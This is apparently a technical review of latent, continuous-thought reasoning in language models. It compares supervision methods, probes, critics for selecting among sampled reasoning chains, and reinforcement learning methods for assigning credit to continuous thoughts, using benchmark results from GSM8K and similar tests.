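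Reconstruction, which works like SIM-CoT's decoder, raised accuracy from the curriculum's 31.2% to 39.1%, but that run also used twice as many vectors per step. With one vector per step in both, the gain was 3.7 points, or about two standard errors on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, before allowing for variation between training runs. Resetting the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model's weights) at each new stage had a larger effect. When Chen's team didn't reset it, the curriculum's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 24.7%.

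Matching step embeddings made the curriculum worse. An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent a token at its input, and this method pushed each thought towards the average embedding of the tokens in its step. Averaging loses the order of the tokens, so "6 − 4" and "4 − 6" have the same target. The researchers conclude that the target is inherently flawed, but the lost information explains only a small part of the drop to 23.2%, since a model given the exact averages in place of thoughts reached 41.2%. Most of the drop must come from the difficulty of learning to produce such vectors. The result doesn't rule out matching vectors in general. CODI also minimises a distance between vectors, but its target is the hidden state of a model that has read the solution in order.

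### Why training on answers alone failed

Chen and colleagues identify two failures in the answer-only runs. The first is that the loss gradient was strong at the first thought but weak at the other five, so training did little to make the later thoughts useful.

The first thought receives the strongest signal, although Shen and colleagues had worried that it would be learned poorly because it is furthest from the answer. This may be because the answer in a transformer can attend directly to every thought, and the first thought also influences all the later ones.

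During training, the thoughts also moved away from the region where the embeddings of written steps lie. This is weaker evidence of failure, because a vector could hold useful information even if it is far from any word's embedding. The embedding-matching run also shows that pulling thoughts towards that region doesn't make them useful.

Reconstruction without the curriculum gave every thought its own target, but accuracy stayed at 18.2% and the first thought still dominated the gradients. Chen's team suggests that the model stored enough in each vector for the decoder to reconstruct its target, but didn't use most of the vectors to produce the answer. The curriculum prevents this while written steps remain, because the model has to predict the next step from the thoughts before it.

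The protection may weaken once the text is gone. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracks the faithfulness of reasoning during training. It reports that Coconut's chains lost responsiveness at the stage where they became fully latent, or one stage earlier, while written reasoning stayed near 0.7 on the same measure throughout.

### What a probe can recover from a thought

To compare what the thoughts contained, Chen and colleagues froze the trained models, collected their vectors and trained another GPT-2 to write out the matching step from each vector. They call this a probe, though it is a text decoder and not a classifier. Its loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the written step S, given the thought L. The information that the thought carries about the step is

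I(L; S) = H(S) − H(S | L)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the step before seeing the thought, and H(S | L) is the uncertainty after. The probe's loss can't be lower than H(S | L) on average, so a low loss shows that the thought contains information about the step, but a high loss may only mean that the probe failed to find it.

The models ranked in the same order when the probe was a smaller transformer, with losses of 0.375 for the curriculum with reconstruction, 0.722 for the curriculum alone and 0.824 for answer-only training. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of 69%, 49% and 44%. The researchers conclude that the information preserved in the thoughts strictly limits reasoning accuracy.

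The paper's own results don't support so strong a claim. The model trained to match embeddings had the highest loss, 1.097, yet its accuracy of 23.2% beat answer-only training. Reconstruction without the curriculum had a loss of 0.775, close to the curriculum's 0.722, but its accuracy was 13 points lower. The model trained to make its steps reconstructable also did best on a test of reconstruction, which is unsurprising. And as the paper describes the procedure, the model's input includes earlier written steps when it produces the vectors. A model that reasons entirely in continuous thoughts has no such text.

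Even a perfect score would show only that a thought contains the step, not that the answer depends on it. Removing the thoughts gives some evidence of whether it does. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for several methods. On GSM8K, CODI with Llama 3.2 1B was still about 30% accurate without them. Shen and colleagues got about the same accuracy from direct answers, so the thoughts seem to account for all of CODI's improvement over answering directly. On ProsQA, removing the thoughts hardly changed the accuracy of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT. Only the accuracy of CoLaR, which trains thoughts to match averages over short runs of tokens, fell to about the 50% expected from guessing.

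Cui's team concludes that stronger supervision reduces this kind of shortcut. CoLaR fits that conclusion, but SIM-CoT could still solve ProsQA without its continuous thoughts, even though it also ties each one to a written step.

### Larger models and a looped transformer

Answer-only training also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, where Chen's team got 33.8% from thoughts trained on answers, 33.0% from direct answers and 60.2% from written reasoning. On ProntoQA, a logic test, GPT-2 scored 78.6% with either answer-only thoughts or direct answers, and 97.4% with the curriculum.

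A different architecture changes the picture. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, introduced LOTUS, which refines all its thoughts together instead of producing them one after another. It places six blocks of 25 vectors between the question and the answer, one block per written step, and repeatedly runs the whole model over them. If E holds the learned starting vectors and h the current thoughts, each pass computes

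h_new = f(E + h_old | question)

After the last pass, each of the 150 vectors has to predict one token of the written solution through the model's ordinary output layer. The loss on these predictions is added to the loss on the answer. The trained model answers problems without converting the vectors to tokens.

On Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 62.3% for CODI with SIM-CoT. Its reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per problem, while written reasoning took 339. When the training solutions used full sentences, LOTUS scored 68.1% with a reasoning time of 141 milliseconds, and written reasoning scored 68.4% with a reasoning time of 964 milliseconds. Written solutions can therefore train continuous thoughts that nearly match the accuracy of written reasoning in a 3-billion-parameter model, at least on school arithmetic.

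This doesn't compress the solution much, though. A written solution in this setting averages about 28 tokens, far fewer than LOTUS's 150 vectors, and each vector with a target is trained towards a single token. LOTUS comes close to drafting the whole solution in parallel and keeping the draft as vectors. It reached only 49.7% with one vector per step.

Fan and colleagues also trained the looped model on answers alone, and it scored 63.3%, 25 points above the 38.3% for direct answers. The near-total failure that Chen and colleagues observed therefore does not hold for all continuous thoughts. Looping, parallel refinement, the larger number of vectors and the larger model could all have helped. Supervision from written steps still added almost 7 points.

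The answer-only model is also a problem for the claim that accuracy depends on how much of the written step the thoughts preserve. Reading the vectors through the output layer recovered the right token 70.9% of the time with full supervision but only 9.4% with answers alone, yet the answer-only model still solved most of the problems. Its vectors may have held the same steps in a form the output layer couldn't decode, or it may have solved the problems in another way.

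### Does imitation set a ceiling?

Hao and colleagues hoped that continuous thoughts might represent reasoning more effectively than human language does. Training these thoughts to reproduce written steps limits how far they can depart from language. In the circle problem, if the written solution counts lines and crossings, SIM-CoT's loss penalises a thought that encodes a different valid derivation. If the written solution relies on the false doubling rule instead, the loss rewards a thought that encodes that rule. Cui and colleagues found a related drawback: thoughts with stronger supervision kept fewer alternatives open.

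The restriction is not absolute. Fan and colleagues looked for numbers that appear in a valid alternative solution but not in the reference one. In 64% of cases, at least one vector had such a number among its top five predictions. With 150 vectors, some of these matches could be coincidental, but the numbers also typically received about 50 times the probability of random control numbers.

A more serious objection is that imitation can't produce anything better than the solutions it imitates. When Chen's team replaced every written token with its own vector, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but didn't exceed it, and they inferred that the quality of the written supervision limits accuracy. Yet the team's own curriculum scored 97.4% on ProntoQA, against 80.8% for written reasoning, and SIM-CoT also beat written reasoning on GPT-2.

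*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest evidence against the limit. In its method, Latent-SFT, an encoder compresses each short stretch of a written solution into a weighted mixture of token embeddings, and the model learns to predict those mixtures. On GSM8K, Latent-SFT scored 52.4% with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning, and 62.4% with the 3B model, compared with 61.1%. The written baseline for the smaller model was rather weak, since Shen and colleagues reached 54.1% with the same model and written solutions of similar length.

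On harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with Latent-SFT and 73.8% with written reasoning. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the scores were 19.2% and 17.7%. But the researchers limited all reasoning to about 4,000 tokens, and the written solutions to AIME problems averaged 4,016, so many of them were probably cut off before they were finished. Latent-SFT used fewer than 1,500 vectors on average.

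None of these comparisons tests the objection directly, because a model that writes its reasoning can be much worse than the solutions it learned from. GPT-2 trained on nearly perfect solutions still solved only 43% of new problems. Continuous thoughts could beat written reasoning just by avoiding some of the mistakes a model makes when it writes, without containing any method that was missing from the solutions. A direct test would need problems that the available solutions get wrong or don't cover.

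Training without written steps would avoid the ceiling, if it can be made to work. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) replaces Coconut's schedule of deleted steps with problems of increasing difficulty, and the model moves to harder problems when its accuracy on the task reaches 90%. Another option is to train first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on final answers, which can reward a thought that the model would not have learned from any written solution.

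## Can a critic tell good continuous thoughts from bad ones?

A developer can try to improve a trained model's answers by sampling several chains of continuous thoughts for the same problem and using a critic to choose among them. Two studies of this approach seem to contradict each other. One found that critics could barely separate good thoughts from bad ones in Coconut, while the other reported almost perfect classification of Huginn's internal states.

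### Sampling different thoughts

Coconut always produces the same thoughts for the same question, so a critic has no alternatives to choose from unless something adds randomness. In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use dropout only in training, to keep a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Wang, Vu and colleagues kept it on while the model produced its six thoughts and turned it off for the written answer.

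With GPT-2 on GSM8K, a single run with dropout solved 31.1% of problems, slightly fewer than a run without it. Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct, rose to 38.7% with four samples, 42.6% with 16 and 44.4% with 32. On average, the 32 samples for a problem contained only about three different answers.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout with adding random noise to each thought. Dropout more often produced at least one correct answer at nearly every sample size. A moderate amount of randomness worked best with either method, since too little produced the same answer repeatedly and too much disrupted the reasoning.

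How much a critic can help also depends on the model. Render-of-Thought, a latent reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems in one run without dropout. With 16 dropout samples per problem, at least one answer was correct for 39.7% of problems, so even a perfect critic choosing among the samples could add only about two points.

### Critics for Coconut's thoughts

To train their critics, Wang and colleagues sampled five chains for each training problem and kept one for each distinct final answer. They ran ten rollouts from each thought and gave the thought a hard label and a soft label. The critics were copies of Coconut with a small scoring network on top. The results with 16 samples per problem were as follows:

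| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 31.1% |
| Model's own confidence | 31.4% |
| Majority vote | 32.2% |
| Outcome critic | 32.4% |
| Step critic, soft labels | 32.4% |
| Step critic, hard labels | 33.4% |
| Perfect selection | 42.6% |

The best critic gained 2.3 of the 11.5 available points, or about a fifth. It beat the majority vote by 1.2 points, or 16 of the 1,319 test problems. Wang and colleagues note that similar critics improve results much more when the reasoning is written. Voting hardly helps Coconut either, because its samples tend to give the same wrong answer. Of 32 samples, an average of 9.8 were correct and 15.9 gave the most common wrong answer.

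Wang's team also tested whether the step critic could classify individual thoughts, counting a thought as good if any of 20 rollouts reached the right answer. The critic's precision, the share of accepted thoughts that were good, was 41.6%. Accepting every thought would give 28.2%.

The critic's precision was low partly because good thoughts were rare. It accepted 77.3% of good thoughts and 42.6% of bad ones, so its precision would have been 64% if the two kinds had been equally common, as they were in its training data. A stricter threshold could raise precision but wouldn't change which sample scored highest.

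### Do good and bad thoughts look different?

The researchers looked for an explanation in the geometry of the thoughts. They measured how evenly the vectors spread across their dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.0134 for good thoughts and 0.0130 for bad ones. Sparsity, which is high when a few dimensions dominate a vector, was 0.21 for good thoughts and 0.22 for bad ones. The paths from one thought to the next were also similar in curvature, smoothness and directness. Wang and colleagues conclude that good and bad thoughts are not geometrically distinct enough for a critic to tell them apart.

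These measurements don't establish that good and bad thoughts are hard to tell apart, because the two groups could have the same spread and sparsity and still be easy to separate. For example, if good thoughts clustered around +1 in some direction and bad ones around −1, a critic could separate them perfectly by checking the sign. The direction could also differ between problems, in which case a plot of all the thoughts together would show good and bad ones mixed even if each problem's thoughts were easy to separate. The critic's weak results are better evidence that the difference is hard to learn, at least with this training.

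The team also tested whether Coconut used its thoughts at all, by gradually replacing them with random noise.

| Share of noise in each thought | Pass@5 | Average correct answers out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.2% | 1.55 |
| 20% | 38.7% | 1.50 |
| 40% | 34.8% | 1.24 |
| 60% | 20.3% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 15.6% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 12.6% | 0.32 |

The paper emphasises that the model could still solve some problems without its thoughts. But the average accuracy of a single sample fell from 31% to 6%, so the thoughts affected most of the correct answers. GPT-2 reaches 16.5% when trained to answer directly, which suggests that pure noise disrupted the model as well as removing information.

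### A classifier for Huginn

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, which refines the vectors for each token over 32 passes. Huginn starts from random vectors, so different random seeds give different chains without dropout. The researchers sampled five answers per training problem, or 50 for the small programming set, and labelled each chain by whether its answer was correct. They then trained a separate two-layer transformer to predict that label from the states. This critic reads intermediate states but gives one score to the whole chain, so it is an outcome critic.

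To choose an answer, the method draws 20 samples and gives each a score r between 0 and 1. It then picks one of them at random and accepts it with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

Here r_max is the highest of the 20 scores and β controls how strict the method is. If the method rejects a sample, it picks again. With β = 0.1 and three samples scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.002, so the method returns them 73%, 27% and 0.2% of the time. As β approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N selection. A larger β keeps the choices closer to the model's original distribution, which limits the damage when the classifier overrates a wrong answer.

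| Test set | Classifier's ROC-AUC | Single sample | Majority vote | Latent Thinking Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 0.987 | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 0.807 | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.671 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.7% |

The classifier was most accurate on SVAMP, but the gain there was much smaller than on GSM8K.

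Du and colleagues also prove that using an imperfect classifier instead of a perfect one lowers accuracy by at most √(4ε/β), where ε is the largest error in any score. This guarantee is weak. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is still 63 percentage points. A high ROC-AUC does not imply a small ε, contrary to what they suggest, because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

### Why near-perfect classification added two points

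Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, and researchers sample ten answers to each. A critic that detects which problem is easy might score every answer to the easy problem 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Every correct answer then scores higher than every wrong one, so the ROC-AUC is 1. But using the critic to pick an answer to each problem still solves only one of the two, the same as picking at random, because the ten answers to each problem are either all correct or all wrong.

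Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled ROC-AUC = λ · (ROC-AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) · (ROC-AUC between problems)

λ is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which both answers are to the same problem. A critic that recognises only difficulty scores 0.5 within problems, but if λ is tiny, the pooled figure can still be close to 1.

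Experiments on written reasoning show how misleading scores on pooled answers can be. To reconstruct a published result, Bulut trained a probe on the hidden states after four tokens of reasoning. Its ROC-AUC was 0.849 on pooled answers but 0.496 within problems, which is no better than guessing. On another collection of 192,315 solutions, predicting whether a solution was correct from the success rate of other attempts at the same problem gave an ROC-AUC of 0.873, without using the solution itself. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a measure of how strongly models preferred their chosen tokens and found an ROC-AUC of 0.799 on pooled answers but 0.583 within questions. On average, 99.05% of the answer pairs compared in the pooled score came from different questions.

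The imbalance is even greater on SVAMP. With 20 samples for each of the 1,000 test problems, Huginn got 454 problems wrong every time and 486 right every time. Only 60 had both correct and wrong answers. The whole test set has about 100 million pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, but at most 6,000 of them (100 for each of those 60 problems) come from the same problem. Ordering all 6,000 incorrectly would lower the pooled ROC-AUC by less than 0.0001, so the classifier's 0.987 is almost no evidence that it can choose between answers to the same problem.

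But it does explain the small gain. Perfect selection would solve 486 + 60 problems, or 54.6%. The method reached 53.8%, gaining 2.1 of the 2.9 available points.

Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer passes, which produced more varied answers. Subtracting the problems Huginn always solved from the reported accuracies gives an estimate of how well the classifier did on the mixed problems.

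| Passes per token | Never solved | Always solved | Mixed | Mixed problems solved by a random choice | Mixed problems solved with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 427 | 437 | 136 | about 66 | about 123 |
| 24 | 446 | 468 | 86 | about 47 | about 81 |
| 32 | 454 | 486 | 60 | about 31 | about 53 |

The classifier chose correctly on roughly nine out of ten mixed problems, compared with about half for a random choice. This is much better evidence than the ROC-AUC that the classifier can separate good chains from bad ones. But choosing a correct answer from many samples doesn't require near-perfect scores. If 10 of 20 samples are correct and the scores follow normal distributions, a within-problem ROC-AUC of 0.75 is enough to pick a correct answer about 87% of the time.

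The gain on GSM8K must also come from differences within problems. Du and colleagues give the breakdown only for SVAMP, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain on GSM8K they achieved.

### Is the classifier judging the thoughts or the answer?

Huginn refines vectors at every token it writes, including those in the answer. The classifier averages these vectors over the entire output, so its input includes the ones that produced the answer. It could therefore succeed by detecting a wrong answer after the model has written it.

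The paper reports that the classifier works even with only the first few passes, but this doesn't mean that it predicts the result early in the response, because Huginn finishes all 32 passes for one token before it generates the next. By the first pass for the fiftieth token, Huginn has already generated the first 49, and the new state can contain information about them.

Restricting the classifier to certain tokens is more informative. On GSM8K, its ROC-AUC was 0.742 with the first ten tokens, 0.863 with the last ten and 0.884 with all of them, so much of its accuracy came from later in the output. On SVAMP, the first ten tokens gave 0.980, but the answer to a simple arithmetic problem may fit within them. All these figures pool different problems, so even the early signal could reflect how difficult each problem is.

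The step critic for Coconut had a harder task because it scored thoughts produced before the written answer. This could explain some of the apparent conflict between the two studies, as could their different models and sources of randomness.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested prediction from an earlier point in another looped model, Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Like Huginn, Ouro writes text. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded outputs that had stated an answer by then.

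On a synthetic logic task, the probe scored the correct answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, each from a single question. On GSM8K, with a longer excerpt of 96 tokens, it did so in 53% of 253 pairs, too close to chance to show an effect. A classifier that read only the text did about as well on the logic pairs, so the hidden states may have added little information beyond the text.

The probe was also less useful for selection than it first appeared. Kirin had a probe choose among four finished answers to each of 39 logic questions, where each group of four included both correct and incorrect answers. The probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only simple features, such as an answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most groups contained an answer with no readable conclusion, which was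 easy to rule out. With that shortcut removed, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector on 24, a difference too small to show whether the probe is better.

### Training a critic to compare thoughts

The Coconut critics had little chance to learn how chains for the same problem differ. Wang and colleagues removed chains with duplicate answers, which left an average of 1.32 chains per training problem, so at least 68% of the problems had only one. A critic can reduce its loss on such data by learning which problems Coconut usually solves.

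You and colleagues trained their critic, LatentRM, to compare thoughts from the same problem. They sampled eight chains for each problem and ran 128 rollouts from every thought. They left out problems on which all eight chains were correct or all were wrong. At each step t, the critic gives chain n a score r_t^(n), and the scores are turned into shares that add up to 1:

p_t^(n) = exp(r_t^(n)) / Σ_m exp(r_t^(m))

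loss = − Σ_t Σ_n y_t^(n) · log p_t^(n)

The label y_t^(n) comes from the thought's success rate in the rollouts. Suppose the thoughts in two chains succeed 75% and 25% of the time. A critic whose scores depend only on the problem gives both thoughts the same score, so each has a share of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. To reach the minimum of 0.56, a critic must score the better thought higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a critic can't lower it by estimating how hard the problem is.

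Best-of-N selection adds up the critic's scores for the six thoughts in each chain and picks the chain with the highest total. You et al. removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard (larger numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| LatentRM | 35.4% | 7.8% |
| Critic trained without comparisons | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Critic with labels from the final answer only | 30.7% | 6.0% |
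| Untrained critic | 28.9% | 5.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.6% | 6.1% |

The paper reports the sample count for this test as 8 in one place and 32 in another, but the comparison between rows is still useful. Training on comparisons added 1.9 points on GSM8K, and without it the critic did no better than a majority vote. Rollout labels mattered even more, presumably because a label from the final answer gives all six thoughts in a chain the same credit.

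LatentRM's gain looks smaller when compared with Coconut run without dropout, which solved 34.0% of problems in one attempt. An untrained critic chooses more or less at random, so its 28.9% is probably close to the accuracy of a single sample with dropout. Much of LatentRM's improvement therefore made up for accuracy lost to dropout sampling. In a separate test with four samples per problem, at least one sample was correct for 46.7% of problems, but LatentRM solved only 34.5%. This was half a point more than the single run without dropout and required four times as many thoughts.

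The critics for Coconut and Huginn differ less than their headline results suggest. Both can detect some differences between chains for the same problem. The evidence is stronger for Huginn, but its classifier also had access to the answer. Training Coconut's critic on direct comparisons helps, but it still misses most of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a single ordinary run.

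### Why a critic belongs to one model

A critic for written reasoning can score solutions from many models because the models share a language, but continuous thoughts have no shared vocabulary. Suppose a simple critic scores a thought h by the dot product w · h. Another model could store the same information with its coordinates rotated, so that the thought (1, 0) became (0, 1). A critic with w = (1, 0) would score the thought 1 in the original model and 0 in the other, though both models might give the same answer.

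Wang and colleagues concluded from this that they had to build their critics from Coconut itself. The Huginn classifier shows that a separate network can also learn to read a model's states, as long as it is trained on examples from that model. Either way, a developer can't simply take a critic from a stronger model, and may need a new critic after retraining the model.

Closely related models can be an exception. Kirin trained probes to rank candidate answers using Ouro-RLTT's states, then applied them unchanged to the two earlier checkpoints it was trained from. Their accuracy was within 2.8 percentage points of that of probes trained on those checkpoints. These models probably represent information in similar ways because they share most of their training.

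Transfer between tasks is easier because the model stays the same. Du and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one dataset usually helped Huginn on others. A classifier trained on CommonsenseQA improved selection on mathematics problems, and one trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialised ones.

This is encouraging for a developer who wants one critic for many tasks. But questions about everyday knowledge teach a classifier little about checking arithmetic, so it was more likely detecting a general sign that Huginn's answer was unreliable, such as states that failed to settle. Such a sign can help choose among samples, but it would miss errors that have the same internal pattern as the model's correct answers.

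Such transfer isn't guaranteed either. When Kirin used the candidate-ranking probes to predict which of the model's own answers were correct, the probes had a ROC-AUC between 0.35 and 0.48, at or below chance. That test had only 16 questions, but it used the same model and a closely related task.

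## Can final answers assign credit to continuous thoughts?

A critic that selects among samples doesn't change the model's thoughts. Reinforcement learning could improve them by letting the model try different thoughts and reinforcing those that lead to right answers. Answer-only supervised training, which failed on Coconut-style models, only taught the model to predict a reference answer, without having it try different thoughts.

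It is hard to assign credit to continuous thoughts from final answers, for two reasons. First, Coconut produces the same thoughts each time it gets the same question, so there are no better and worse ones to compare. Second, even when the thoughts vary, the model usually samples its written answer, so a good thought can lead to a wrong answer by chance.

### Giving the model different thoughts to try

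GRPO also needs a probability for each choice it reinforces, and a deterministic vector has none. One response is to apply GRPO to the text alone, as *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does with Switch. This version of Qwen3-8B writes most of its reasoning as text but can produce continuous thoughts between two special tokens. The objective has no term for the thoughts. They change only because training makes each rewarded token more probable by adjusting the computation that produced it, including earlier thoughts.

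Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.7% to 79.3%, close to the 80.6% that the same base model reached when trained on written solutions. But Switch still wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem, and the share of problems on which it used any continuous thoughts fell from 81% to 58%. Much of the gain may therefore come from improvements in its written reasoning.

You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, gave Coconut and CODI real alternatives. Their method, SLPO, uses dropout to vary the thoughts and a normal distribution to supply the missing probabilities. At each step it runs the model four times with different dropout and calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the resulting vectors. It then scores the thought h that the model used:

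log-probability of h = −(d/2) · log(2πσ²) − |h − μ|² / (2σ²)

Here d is the number of dimensions. Training moves μ towards h if the attempt beats the other attempts at the problem, and away from h otherwise. Every thought in an attempt gets the same credit.

With SLPO, GSM8K accuracy without dropout rose only from 34.1% to 35.6% for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 55.2% to 55.3% for CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. Pass@8 rose more, from 45.8% to 49.1% for Coconut and from 63.9% to 65.1% for CODI. SLPO also lets the model control when it stops thinking, which may account for part of these gains.

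Hybrid reasoning policy optimisation (HRPO), from Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, borrows its randomness from ordinary tokens. At each reasoning step the model samples a token with embedding e. It also averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, to get a vector h. The next input combines the two:

next input = a · e + √(1 − a²) · (i · h)

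The model learns the gates a and i. Since a starts close to 1, the model's input at first comes almost entirely from the sampled token. At a = 0.99, the second term has a weight of 0.14. When the researchers used raw hidden states as inputs instead, the model produced nonsense and earned no reward. They attribute this failure to the mismatch between hidden states and the embeddings that the model normally receives.

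With Qwen2.5-3B, HRPO averaged 70.0% on five tests of mathematics and science, while GRPO on written reasoning averaged 69.1%. HRPO still gives each attempt a single advantage based on one answer, so it does not correct for luck in writing the answer.

### Separating a good thought from a lucky answer

Suppose one thought leads to the right answer 70% of the time and another 50%. If we sample one answer from each, the better thought scores higher in 35% of comparisons, lower in 15%, and ties in the rest. If we sample four answers from each, its average score is higher in 60% of comparisons and lower in 17%.

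Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Credit*, built a training method on this kind of averaging. In their method, LTC, a thought is the whole sequence of vectors that the model produces before its answer. To vary it, they add Gumbel noise, random numbers from a particular skewed distribution, to the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The next input z is a mixture of token embeddings E_v:

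q = softmax((token scores + Gumbel noise) / temperature)

z = Σ_v q(v) · E_v / |q|

Suppose only two tokens matter, "add" with a score of 2 and "multiply" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the mixture without noise is 73% "add" and 27% "multiply". Adding noise of −0.3 to the first score and +1.2 to the second changes the mixture to 38% "add" and 62% "multiply". The model can therefore explore a different mixture without choosing either word. GRPO can use the noise distribution to replace the missing probability.

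LTC then holds each thought fixed, samples M answers from it and averages their rewards. It calculates separate advantages for thought i and for each answer j written from it:

μ_i = (r_i1 + … + r_iM) / M

thought advantage = (μ_i − mean of all μ) / standard deviation of all μ

answer advantage = (r_ij − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

With two thoughts and four answers each, the result might be as follows.

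| Thought | Rewards of its answers | Average | Thought advantage | Answer advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +1 | +1, +1, +1, −1 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 |

Thought A receives +1 even though one of its answers is wrong. Only the words of that answer receive −1, whereas ordinary GRPO would also have given −1 to the thought in that attempt.

With only two thoughts, the normalisation gives them advantages of +1 and −1 however small the gap between their averages, unless the averages are equal. If both thoughts have a true success rate of 50%, their averages over four answers still differ in 73% of cases, and LTC then reinforces one of them at full strength. These errors cancel out over many problems, but they make training noisier.

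LTC also trains the model to reproduce its better thoughts without the noise. An extra loss pulls the model's noise-free mixtures towards the sampled ones, with weights proportional to the exponential of the thought advantage. In the example, thought A gets 88% of the weight and thought B 12%.

Zhao's team compared LTC with HRPO, GRPO and a GRPO variant that samples several answers from each written chain of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on the same five tests that Yue's group used.

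| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.45% | 68.47% |
| GRPO with several answers per written thought | 68.59% | 71.62% |
| HRPO | 69.28% | 74.08% |
| LTC | 70.16% | 75.31% |

LTC leads HRPO by about one point at both sizes, but the team reports no repeated training runs to show whether that gap is reliable. On the 3B model, LTC scored only slightly above the 70.0% that Yue and colleagues themselves reported for HRPO. GRPO's 7B average is low mainly because it scored 61.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which the 3B model scored 81.8%.

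Sampling more answers per thought seemed to help. With two thoughts per problem, GSM8K accuracy was 82.27% with one answer per thought, 84.46% with four and 84.52% with eight. Moving from one answer to four also quadruples the number of answers the model learns from, so it is fairer to compare runs with the same total. At eight answers per problem, two thoughts with four answers each gave 84.46%, and four thoughts with two answers each gave 82.49%. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which biases them upward. In a related experiment, accuracy fell from 84.6% at the best checkpoint to 83.4% at the last.

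It is also harder to tell thoughts apart with this method once the model has improved. Zhao and colleagues sampled four thoughts for each of 256 GSM8K problems and 40 answers from each thought. Before training, the variance in success rate between thoughts was 0.0244, and the variance among answers from the same thought was 0.0376. After training, the variance between thoughts fell to 0.0043, while the variance among answers rose to 0.0568. Averaging four answers per thought divides the variance among answers by four, but the result is still more than three times the variance between thoughts. With four answers per thought, the estimated order of two thoughts was wrong 44.5% of the time, counting a tie as half an error, compared with 50% for guessing.

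The smaller differences could mean that nearly all the thoughts had become good, or that the answers had come to depend less on the thoughts.

### Credit for every loop

Looped models such as Huginn and Ouro write ordinary tokens, so GRPO can train them without any substitute for a probability. Yet Ouro's developers found that reinforcement learning added little. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, argue that GRPO was rewarding only the prediction from the last of Ouro's four loops. Their method, RLTT, passes the state after every loop through the output layer, which gives four predictions for each token. It then replaces GRPO's log-probability with a weighted sum:

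contribution of a token = A · Σ_t ω_t · log P_t(token)

A is the advantage of the whole attempt, P_t is the prediction after loop t, and the weights ω_t add up to 1. Suppose the sampled token's probability is 20%, 50%, 70% and 80% after the four loops. GRPO uses only the last loop's log probability, log 0.8, or −0.22. With equal weights, RLTT's weighted sum of log probabilities is −0.72, and more than half of that comes from the first loop. After a right answer, RLTT therefore trains the model to predict the token as early as the first loop.

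RLTT doesn't identify which loop helped, since all four share one advantage. But it avoids reinforcing an early mistake that a later loop corrects, because it trains every loop towards the token the model finally produced. The choice of loop weights made little difference. On MATH-500, equal weights gave 85.0%, weights that rose with each loop gave 86.8%, and weights from Ouro's estimate of when to stop gave 86.0%.

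| Ouro 2.6B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five mathematics tests | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.6% | 13.3% | 38.8% | 64.5% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 65.2% |
| RLTT | 86.0% | 33.3% | 51.2% | 71.8% |

These gains are much larger than LTC's, and most held up when Williams and Tureci sampled answers with ten random seeds. However, this doesn't test how much results vary between training runs.

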